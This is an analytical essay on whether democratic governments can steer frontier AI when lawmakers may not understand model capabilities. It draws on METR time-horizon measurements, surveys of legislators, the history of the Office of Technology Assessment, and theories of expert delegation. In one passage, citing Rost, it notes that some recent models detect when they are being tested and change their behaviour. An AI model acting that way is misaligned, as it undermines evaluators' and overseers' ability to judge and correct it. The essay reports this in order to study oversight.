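# Can democratic governments steer AI when policymakers may not understand what the systems can do?

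## What it would mean for a government to steer AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the mix of laws, public agencies, agreements and informal pressure through which societies try to shape how people build and use AI. Ten years ago it mostly concerned narrow systems, such as software that recognises faces or ranks job applicants. The hardest disputes today are about general-purpose models, which can each write software, summarise case law and look for security holes in a bank's network. Only a few companies have the money, chips and staff to build the best models. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

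A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that builds such models. A model falls behind the frontier when somebody releases a better one, so a law on frontier models applies to a changing set of systems.

Campaigners, researchers and some executives at AI companies want governments to direct AI. This is difficult because the technology changes within months, and the people who know it best work for the companies that governments would be directing.

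### Capabilities and their measurement

A *capability* is what an AI system can do when competently used, whether or not anyone has observed it yet. A model may be able to break into a certain kind of server months before anyone asks it to try. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it stays within its instructions. Success in an evaluation is good evidence of a capability, but failure is weaker evidence of its absence, since the testers may have set the model up badly. When METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, moved its tests from one software framework to another, two of the five models it compared scored significantly lower on the same tasks.

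*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them, or estimates the time where it has no reliable record. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits the curve log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*, where *t* is the human time, *p* is the model's chance of success, and *a* and *b* are estimated separately for each model. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is *t* = e^(*a*/*b*).

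Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, with a confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). That is a sixteenfold rise in little more than a year, though the comparison is inexact because METR corrected an error in its method between the two figures. The "at least" also reflects the limits of the test as much as the model's ability. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed humans on just five of those.

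A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives each a clear criterion of success, and compares the model with something like a new hire who has never seen the project before, so the result does not mean that the model can do any two-day job.

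How far the results carry over to ordinary work is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's charts with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, METR's horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours. For real tasks inside the two companies, Naam gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after making his own adjustment, and nine at Google. He also thinks real-world performance is growing much more slowly than forecasters assume. It is still growing, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According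 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on work where a computer can check the answer but lagged on work that takes judgement.

Statisticians have also questioned the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, suggests that a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The doubling time is probably the figure that matters to a legislature. If horizons double every four months, a bill that takes a year to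 pass will govern models with horizons eight times as long as when it was drafted. If the true rate is half that, they will still be nearly three times as long.

### Steering, and what it is not

*Steering* here means deliberately changing the pace, direction or distribution of AI development, rather than reacting to its effects. Much of what governments do about AI falls outside this definition. They use it, as the US Department of War does in military planning. They fund it through research grants or tax benefits for data centres. They also react to its effects. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is trying to set up a centre where government and industry can share information about AI-related threats. The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to examine this effort, among several others (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

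Steering AI overlaps with adopting it and with compensating people it harms. A ministry that buys only models that have passed an independent audit is both adopting AI and steering it, and a liability law that compensates victims will also change what a careful company builds. Whether a policy counts as steering AI depends on its purpose. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A town that turns away a data centre to protect its water supply is not steering AI, even though it may slow AI development very slightly.

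Pace is how fast capabilities grow. The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, and its director argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good law, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

The direction of AI is the kind of systems developers build and the safeguards they include. Some members of Congress want to require certain companies to keep a "kill switch", a working way to stop their systems in the event of a breach. Under that rule, a company could build as fast as it liked, as long as it could still shut its systems down.

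Distribution concerns who gets the capabilities, who profits from them and who is left worse off. Export controls on AI chips are a clear case of a government already making such decisions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records in which the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, none of which had shipped by then. One measure can work along several dimensions. Refusing those licences would have slowed Chinese developers as well as changing who holds the chips.

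### Which part of the government

"The government" is shorthand for bodies that know different things and hold different powers. "Policymaker" means anyone who makes or directs public policy: legislators and their staff, ministers, and senior officials. "Lawmaker" means only a legislator.

Legislators write statutes, approve spending and can compel testimony, but most of them divide their attention among all the subjects a state deals with. Presidents, ministers and their departments can often act faster, by issuing licences, setting terms for government purchases or privately pressuring a company. They also hold the records of their own decisions, which the public may not see until months later. For example, the chip licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November described the situation as of May.

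Within government, specialist agencies work most directly with AI systems. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, the open-source framework that METR now uses to run its time-horizon tests. This is some evidence that a public body can do technical work that the field's own evaluators rely on. Its American counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. Such agencies may understand a model well but have no power to stop its release.

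Courts rule only on disputes that somebody brings to them, usually after the harm has happened. But they can order a company to hand over documents, and their rulings on liability bind companies that no regulator covers. State and regional governments also have their own powers, which can be considerable in a federal country. American states have passed AI laws while Congress has not agreed on one, and state attorneys general can sue. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats a majority of governorships, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

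A senator's poor grasp of AI is, by itself, weak evidence about what the state as a whole knows. It matters more if the people who understand AI cannot inform the people who decide.

### Where things stood in December 2026

In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety checks in September. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the outgoing Republican majorities had promoted AI development and declined to pass legislation restricting it. Democrats were to take over in January 2027 with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Many bills were in draft, but there was no consensus on the core of a final law. Trump would still be in office and able to veto legislation, and he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Crowell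 & Moring consider the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places binding duties on the providers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026. The United Kingdom had an institute that tests frontier models but no statute on frontier AI.

### The argument in five premises

Many people look at this position and conclude that democratic governments cannot steer AI at all. The journalist Alan Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, makes the case in its popular form, with a run of embarrassing moments from congressional hearings, among them the senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if its users paid nothing. The anecdotes are old, and they concern social media and the early internet. For the number of British MPs with the expertise to question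 AI companies, Rusbridger asked ChatGPT, which named one out of 650. This is thin evidence for a claim that may nonetheless be true, and the claim is only one part of a longer argument:

1. To steer AI, a government must know roughly what the systems can do.
2. Lawmakers do not know this.
3. They cannot find it out well enough, either from the developers or from public agencies.
4. Fear of falling behind makes them postpone rules.
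5. Postponed rules become harder to impose.

The conclusion is that others control the AI transition, the period in which economies and states reorganise around increasingly capable AI. *Control* means the power to change how AI develops by choosing differently, with consequences the chooser could bear.

Premise 1 is partly a matter of definition, and depends heavily on what "roughly" means. A minister who wants to forbid models that can design a pathogen needs some way of telling which models those are. She needs far less to require companies to report serious accidents. Premises 2 and 3 are often confused, but ignorance that a good briefing could cure is a different problem from ignorance that no briefing can. Limits on outsiders' access to information give at least an initial reason to take premise 3 seriously. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should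 they be?* (2026) notes that outside evaluators get only as much access to the companies as company policy allows, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The premises form two separate arguments, so showing that one premise is false does not settle the matter. According to premises 1 to 3, the government cannot steer AI because it cannot see what the systems can do. Premises 4 and 5 are about delay, which can happen even when the government is well informed. A minister who understood every frontier model perfectly might still hold back a rule because she expected a rival country not to adopt it, then find two years later that too many jobs and investments depended on things staying as they were. Better-informed lawmakers would therefore address only the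 first argument. If premise 5 is false, and a government can impose a rule in 2029 about as easily as in 2026, then postponement loses time and may do harm, but the government does not lose control permanently.

The conclusion could be true even if all five premises were false. A country might have knowledgeable lawmakers who act promptly and still control little, because nearly all the frontier developers are in other countries. A government that is able to steer AI but prefers to leave the companies alone does have control in the sense defined above.

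If governments do not control the transition, it is possible that nobody does. No single company can change the course of development without doing itself more harm than it could bear if each developer would slow down only alongside its competitors.

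## What lawmakers know about AI, and how much they need to know

Premise 2, that lawmakers do not know what AI systems can do, is plausible but hard to document. Nobody appears to have published results from a factual test of national legislators' knowledge of AI. The available evidence is politicians' ratings of their own knowledge, polls about what they use and want, and the recollections of people who have briefed them.

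### Surveys and self-ratings

In spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, reporters asked several members of Congress to rate their own understanding of AI from one to ten. Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself 1.5 and Representative Nancy Mace "eight or nine", according to Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem*. Representative Ted Lieu, who majored in computer science, said five, as did Representative Don Bacon, who had read a couple of books on AI. These self-ratings measure confidence rather than knowledge. Lieu probably knew more than Bacon, and Mace did not necessarily know more than Lieu. People who have studied a subject have a better idea of how much there is to know, and may rate themselves lower as a result.

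In May 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs, a sample chosen to resemble the House of Commons. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. This doesn't show how many understood what the systems can do, since someone could know a model's abilities in detail and still have no idea how it will affect the job market. The 2024 general election has also since replaced about half of the House.

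The largest survey covers local officials, who do not vote on national AI laws. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. If they had to make decisions about AI in their current position, 52% said they would feel inadequately informed and 30% adequately informed. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to make AI policy in the next few years, so they had little reason to prepare. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Many officials must therefore have wanted regulation while feeling ill-equipped to decide on it themselves, which is a coherent position if someone else works out the details.

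In a more recent but much smaller poll, from March 2026, forty members of the 132-seat Ohio General Assembly answered six questions anonymously. Most used AI in their legislative work, and 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. The published percentages are consistent with 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 7% of Democrats who preferred state regulation would be one person. The pollsters asked about use and opinions, so the results would have revealed little about lawmakers' knowledge even if every member had responded.

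There is almost no evidence on how much national legislators knew about AI in 2025 and 2026. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports on a survey in which 57% of responding congressional aides favoured a combination of federal and state rules, but that result shows who they think should regulate AI, not how well they understand it. Zambia's parliament collected more relevant evidence when it surveyed all its members and staff before designing its AI training. The survey found uneven knowledge and significant gaps in awareness of AI governance, according to the IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments. There seems to be no comparable survey of Congress or the House of Commons.

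The most detailed account of what national legislators know about AI comes from ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), one of the group's policy advisers, estimates that 80 to 85% of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot for a basic task, such as help with a speech. One parliamentarian assured her that if a company was building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it.

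By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. Her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, also quotes an American advocate who made similar visits in Washington. He met people in at least five congressional offices, some with seats on the Judiciary Committee, who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. One Representative did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's internal workings to see why it gave an answer.

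There are reasons to treat this evidence with caution. The lawmakers chose to accept a 45-minute briefing on AI risk, and it is unclear whether those who accept tend to follow the subject already or to feel behind on it. García Martínez judged their familiarity from conversation. Briefing lawmakers is, in effect, her organisation's business, so it has an interest in their needing briefings. About a third of the lawmakers in her first account later endorsed ControlAI's campaign statement, and over 100 parliamentarians had done so by February 2026, but this is stronger evidence that they were persuaded than that they understood the subject.

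Her description of staffing is easier to check and possibly more important. A British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, so even a very able MP has nobody on staff to ask about AI. Some members of the Lords have no staff at all.

All of this evidence supports premise 2, which is probably true of most legislators as individuals. But the surveys can't be used to estimate how many, because none of them included a question about a particular model's capabilities, which is what the premise concerns.

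### Using AI and knowing what it can do

Journalists have lately used a different measure, which is whether politicians use AI at all. In interviews for *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they never or rarely used it. "Heavens no," said Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, did not think he had ever used it. His committee handles much of the technology legislation, and he would ordinarily become its chair if his party took control of the House. By contrast, Representative Don Beyer went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning, and Senator John Hickenlooper could not believe that any senator did without AI.

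Several interviewees thought it absurd for non-users to oversee AI. Pallone replied in a later statement that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. The comparison is partly sound, since personal use is only one way to learn about a product, and often a poor one. But the state learns about heroin from pharmacologists, doctors and police, so the comparison supports Pallone only if people in similar roles know about AI and he listens to them.

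Using AI can also mislead lawmakers about what it can do. Senator Tim Kaine's main experience of AI was a tool that tries to summarise his email chains and often gets them wrong. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. Senators may use only the most basic AI tools, according to KLCC's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026), so the tools they see at work are probably far less capable than the most advanced systems.

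In 2026 the director of the Congressional Research Service, which writes reports and bill summaries for Congress, told a House committee that the service had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3% of the resulting summaries met its standards, FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* reports. The members were "stunned", and one concluded that policymakers should not have a false sense of security about AI's accuracy. This is sensible advice about bill summaries, but it would be a badly wrong guide to what frontier models can do, because the tests stretched back two years and the service was asking for money to move to more specialised models. In the same year the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tests to measure.

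Using chatbots heavily does not teach congressional staff everything they need to know about what AI can do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff in both chambers use them to write speeches, sort mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. It also reports that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including the time-stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. An aide who uses chatbots for this work every day learns a fair amount about how models write, but not whether a model could find a flaw in a bank's software, because he has never asked one to do that.

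The questions members ask experts are perhaps better evidence of what they know. The Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable that April with AI executives and academics. One member asked about federal workers who put sensitive government data into chatbots. Another worried that a military system might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds. Many brought up Anthropic's announcement that it would limit access to its Mythos model because of what the model could do to banks' and agencies' computer security. These are better questions than the one about how Facebook makes money. They also suggest that members get some of their information from AI companies, since they knew about Mythos because Anthropic had chosen to announce it.

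### Where legislatures get technical advice

Few legislators have understood the technologies they vote on, and legislatures have long employed people to help them. The best-known example was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* explains how it worked. The head of a congressional committee requested a study, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve it. The staff then wrote anything from a quick response to an analysis costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. They sent the full report to the committee and a summary to every member of Congress. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years.

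The Office of Technology Assessment's reports usually set out several policy options with their likely effects and left the choice to Congress. In 1988 the office examined the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence system, which nobody could test under real conditions before a nuclear war. It found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it. Members of Congress could understand that finding, and ask the Pentagon to respond to it, without knowing how to program.

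Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when it cost $22 million a year, as part of Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. The saving was trivial in a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion. The more serious complaint was that major studies often took well over a year. That delay would be a bigger problem today, because a two-year study of what AI models can do would describe models that nobody uses any more. A study of how to license or insure them might stay useful longer.

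The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now does part of the OTA's job. Its science and technology team, set up in 2019, has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, a scholar of Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but no replacement for the OTA. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the OTA, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year. Kosar says Congress could fund one whenever it liked but has not wanted to, partly because voters tend to think it already has too many staff.

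Germany has kept the office of technology assessment that the Bundestag set up in 1990, which a research institute in Karlsruhe runs for parliament. The office delivered a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared. That is quick for a parliamentary body, and it weakens the idea that such offices are bound to report too late.

Where Congress has no permanent office to provide technical expertise, it relies on outside programs. The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place technologists in congressional offices, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains conservative staff. Universities run short courses, such as an MIT seminar on AI for senior congressional staff (invitation in House Committee on Ethics records, 2026). Critics object that many of the fellowships have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good on balance,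 but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire.

Companies fill much of what remains with their own briefings. A briefing from Nvidia on chip exports may be accurate in every sentence and still leave out whatever would hurt Nvidia's sales. Several British MPs and staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear from somebody who talked about risks. Her briefing for ControlAI also had a purpose, and a lawmaker who hears from both Nvidia and ControlAI may still not know which is right.

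Much of lawmakers' ignorance about AI is a choice that would cost little to reverse. The Congressional Research Service requested $1.6 million a year to improve its own AI tools and hire five technical staff. With that money, Congress would have staff who could understand what AI developers publish, though it still would not have access to what they keep private.

### Regulating without mastering

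Most lawmakers may never know much about AI. In *The most overrated AI question asked of politicians*, Combs (2026) thinks voters should not necessarily expect them to be experts, and the history of other technologies partly supports this view.

In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Congress asked for "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and left the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide what met that standard, without specifying how large a trial should be or how to analyse one. Hardly any of the members who voted for the law could have designed a clinical trial, but they understood that companies had been selling drugs without showing that they worked, and that somebody independent should review the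 evidence first.

Congress took much the same approach to regulating nuclear reactors. It asked for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and a specialist commission worked out what that meant for pipes and valves.

According to Premise 1, "a government" must know roughly what AI systems can do. In these examples, that could mean either the whole state or just the people who vote on the law. The premise is plausible for many kinds of rule if it refers to the whole state, because someone had to be able to read the drug trial data. But drug regulation is a counterexample to the claim that lawmakers themselves need this knowledge. They need to know that there is a problem, what sort of evidence would be relevant, and who could judge that evidence.

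The analogy is imperfect, because by 1962 the FDA had existed in some form for more than half a century, with its own doctors and chemists, and Congress was adding a duty to an agency that could already do most of the work. A legislature without such an agency has to know enough to design one, including what the agency may demand from companies and what it may forbid. Badly informed lawmakers can make mistakes that take years to repair. American lawmakers also have less room for vagueness than they did in 1962. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can still delegate decisions to an agency, but it is safer to do so explicitly, which requires some idea of which decisions will come up.

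### Delegation and guardianship

Political theorists have argued for a century about how much voters and officials need to know for democracy to work. The American journalist Walter Lippmann started the modern debate in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that people act on pictures in their heads of a world too large for them to see, and that officials are in much the same position as voters on most subjects. He proposed giving each federal department a bureau of experts, with secure funding, to establish the facts for those who had to decide. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he was more pessimistic. He argued that voters could not direct policy at all, and could only support the people in charge when things went tolerably well and throw them out when they did not.

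In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but thought that rule by experts would fail, because experts who lose touch with the people they serve develop interests of their own and stop learning what the problems are. He compared the expert to a shoemaker, who knows how to mend a shoe, though only the wearer knows where it pinches. This seems right for many of AI's effects. A claims handler whose employer has given half her work to a model knows things about the model that its developer does not. Dewey's comparison is less helpful for catastrophic risks, because nobody feels their effects until the harm has happened.

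Later writers turned this into a division of labour. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano compares citizens to people who choose where a ship should go and leave the sailing to the crew. Citizens choose the aims of policy, such as how much safety they want and how much growth they would give up for it. Politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve those aims. In later work, Christiano argues that expert opinion should filter the theories politicians rely on. They may choose any theory that some serious body of experts holds, but not one that all experts reject. He also argues that each person in the chain between experts and politicians must understand some of what the next one knows. A senator need not understand a machine learning paper if an aide can understand the agency scientist who does.

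The evidence on lawmakers matters most for that second refinement. A legislator who rates his knowledge of AI at 1.5 out of 10 may do little damage if he has a good adviser, but an MP whose only staff answer constituents' letters lacks that expert help, however she rates her own knowledge.

The division of labour depends on trust that the person who delegates cannot fully justify. In a 1985 article, "Epistemic Dependence", the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. Even these experts relied on trust, since some would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that it is often more rational to rely on somebody who knows than to think a question through alone and badly. In later work he adds that the expert must be competent, careful and truthful, and must recognise the limits of her own knowledge.

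In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), Robert Dahl considered whether people who rationally trust experts should also let them rule. Guardianship, an idea that goes back to Plato, is government by a specially qualified minority. Dahl thought it was democracy's most serious rival and that nuclear weapons were the strongest case for it, because the subject was technical and largely secret and mistakes could be fatal to everyone. He also thought Americans had already drifted into guardianship, since a handful of people made nuclear strategy while Congress and the public barely discussed it.

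He objects that a guardian would need moral understanding and the virtue to act on it, as well as technical knowledge. Training in physics or strategy supplies only the technical knowledge. Whether to threaten an enemy's cities to deter an attack is partly a technical question about what the enemy would do and partly a moral question about what it is permissible to threaten. An expert on missiles has no special authority on the moral question.

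Dahl accepts experts but distinguishes delegating authority to them, which the people can reverse, from alienating it, which in practice they cannot. A patient delegates to a surgeon when she can ask questions, get a second opinion and go elsewhere. If the surgeon is the only one in the country and nobody else can read the scans, the patient's consent means little.

### Three conditions for democratic delegation

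These arguments imply that delegation remains democratic only if the legislature, or the voters behind it, can choose competent agents, check their work and replace them. Choosing matters because, on Hardwig's account of trust, relying on experts is rational only with some reason to think that those particular experts are competent and honest. Checking their work addresses Dewey's worry that experts will come to serve their own ends. If lawmakers or voters cannot replace their agents, they have, in Dahl's terms, alienated their authority rather than delegated it.

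Lawmakers can choose good advisers without sharing their expertise. In a 2001 article on which experts a layperson should trust, the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists clues such as track records, the opinions of other experts, and signs of bias or interest. A lawmaker can find out who pays an adviser and whether the adviser's earlier forecasts came true. Transformer sets a sensible standard for training staff, which is that they should know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. Good advisers on AI are hard to recruit, however, because many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that sell them, on pay that Congress cannot match. Most British MPs in the 2023 survey also doubted, rightly or wrongly, that they had competent regulators to delegate to. According to Verdict, 69% lacked confidence in the country's regulators, and fewer than one in ten thought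 the regulators had the necessary skills.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which an overseer must be able to see what an agent does, make the agent justify it, and impose consequences. The paper rates six existing arrangements for overseeing AI and finds the FDA's control of AI medical devices strong on accountability. Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell a device, advisory committees question it in public, and the agency can order a recall or withdraw its approval. Congress oversees the FDA in turn, and its members don't have to evaluate a scan-reading algorithm to do so.

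Rost argues that all such arrangements rest on the assumption that the overseer can independently evaluate what it oversees, and that this assumption weakens as AI systems become more capable. Some recent models can tell when somebody is testing them and change their behaviour. If no agent can evaluate the system, adding more layers of delegation will not help. But the ratings are one analyst's judgement, and Rost concedes that the six cases cannot show whether oversight of frontier models is weak because the models are hard to understand or because governments have so far built weak institutions to oversee them. If weak institutions are the cause, a legislature could do a great deal to improve oversight.

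Congress had the power to replace its adviser, the OTA, but it easily removed the office and put nothing in its place for 24 years. Voluntary commitments, such as the September accord with President Trump, raise the opposite problem. A developer that tests its own model and decides it is safe to release is making a judgement on the public's behalf, but nobody elected by the public appointed it to that role, and no legislature can dismiss it and appoint another. At the April roundtable, the law professor Spencer Overton told members that their constituents were looking to them, not to companies, for protection. In Dahl's terms, leaving these decisions to developers is closer to alienation than to delegation, although Congress could reverse it by passing a law.

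### When experts disagree about a catastrophe

The division between ends and means is hardest to maintain when the question is how much risk of a catastrophe to accept. Suppose a developer has finished a model that would speed up medical research considerably but might also help somebody start a pandemic. Let *B* be the value of the benefits, *C* the harm the catastrophe would do, and *p* the probability that releasing the model would cause it. On the simplest calculation, release is worthwhile if *B* is greater than *pC*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *B*/*C*. Weighing the benefits against the harm is a question about ends, so the legislature sets *B*/*C*. Estimating *p* seems to be a job for experts.

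Suppose the legislature decides to accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. It then asks two respected groups of experts to estimate the risk, *p*. One group says 1 in 100 and the other says 1 in 100,000.

An official might average the two estimates. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is about 1 in 200, which is too dangerous. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1 in 3,200, which is acceptable. So whether the model is released depends on which mean the official uses. Statisticians can explain what each method assumes, but no experiment on the model will show which to use. The official could instead act on the more worrying estimate, but then the decision would depend on who counts as a respected expert, and a single alarmed group could block any release.

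The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because a scientist never has complete proof, she must decide how much evidence is enough before accepting a claim, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An expert who reports that a model is "safe" has therefore already made a judgement about acceptable risk. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should simply state probabilities and let others decide what to do with them. This is good practice, and legislatures should probably insist on it. But it does not entirely separate assessing the risk from deciding how much risk is acceptable, because experts still have to choose which evidence to count and which scenarios to leave out. For an event that has never happened, those choices can greatly change the estimated probability.

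Reactor safety offers a precedent. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that the chance of a serious accident was very low. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. In 1986 the commission finally set a numerical goal, that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. This was clearly a decision about ends, and unelected commissioners made it because Congress had said only that protection should be "adequate". Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, so experts disagree about arguments as much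 as about data.

Giving the decision to expert guardians instead of legislators would not resolve the disagreement, because the guardians would face the same two estimates. Supporters of guardianship might argue that a badly informed majority should not accept a 1 in 100 risk for everyone, if the risk is real. But someone would have to choose which experts became guardians, and expertise cannot settle that choice when the experts disagree. Dahl's argument against guardianship is, if anything, stronger in this case than in the ordinary one.

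Lawmakers would do better to decide in advance how the state should act when experts disagree. When credible estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, the law could require the developer to show why the higher one is wrong before releasing the model, or it could put the burden of proof on those who want to stop the release. Lawmakers could also require the agency to publish the full range of estimates, along with who holds each and who employs them, and have the rule expire after two years to force a review. Or they could ask the public more directly. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl suggested that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens might spend a year or so on a single issue, with experts to advise them, though AI can change a lot in a year.

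To write such a rule, a legislator would need to understand that experts disagree by a factor of a thousand, roughly why, and what kind of evidence would narrow the gap. A good aide could teach her that in an afternoon or two. She would not need to know how the model works. The rule would still be of little use unless at least some of the estimates came from people who had examined the model and had no stake in its release.

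## What developers know and governments do not

According to premise 3, lawmakers cannot learn enough about what AI systems can do from either developers or public agencies. Developers are the obvious people to ask because they train and test a model before outsiders can use it.

An *information asymmetry* exists when one party knows things that another needs to know. The economist George Akerlof made the idea famous with a 1970 article about the used car market, where sellers know far better than buyers which cars are bad. In AI policy, developers have knowledge that governments need.

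Kenneth Arrow, another economist, distinguished two forms of the problem in 1985. *Hidden information* is something the better-informed party knows about the situation, as a mechanic knows what is wrong with a customer's car. *Hidden action* is something that party does without being observed, such as charging for a new part without installing it. For a frontier developer, the hidden information is mainly what its models can do. The hidden action is what the company does with them, including what it gives them access to, whether it switches off their safeguards, and how it responds when something goes wrong. A government could learn from testing that a model can break into servers and still not know that it had already broken into one.

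### Three kinds of ignorance

Companies sometimes withhold what they know about their systems. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The vendor treats its method as a trade secret, so when a defendant challenged his sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check how the program worked. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and told judges not to let the score decide a sentence. Disclosure would remedy this kind of ignorance. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and Rost points out that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access.

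Other facts are public, but officials cannot tell what they mean. A minister who reads that a model has a 16-hour time horizon may wrongly conclude that it can work alone for two working days. She needs someone on her staff with the expertise to notice the mistake, because publishing more figures would not help her.

No one, including developers, knows how capable models will be in three years, or everything that today's models could do if someone found a cleverer way to use them. A law forcing developers to publish everything they know would not answer these questions. Only research can answer them, and it may not do so in time.

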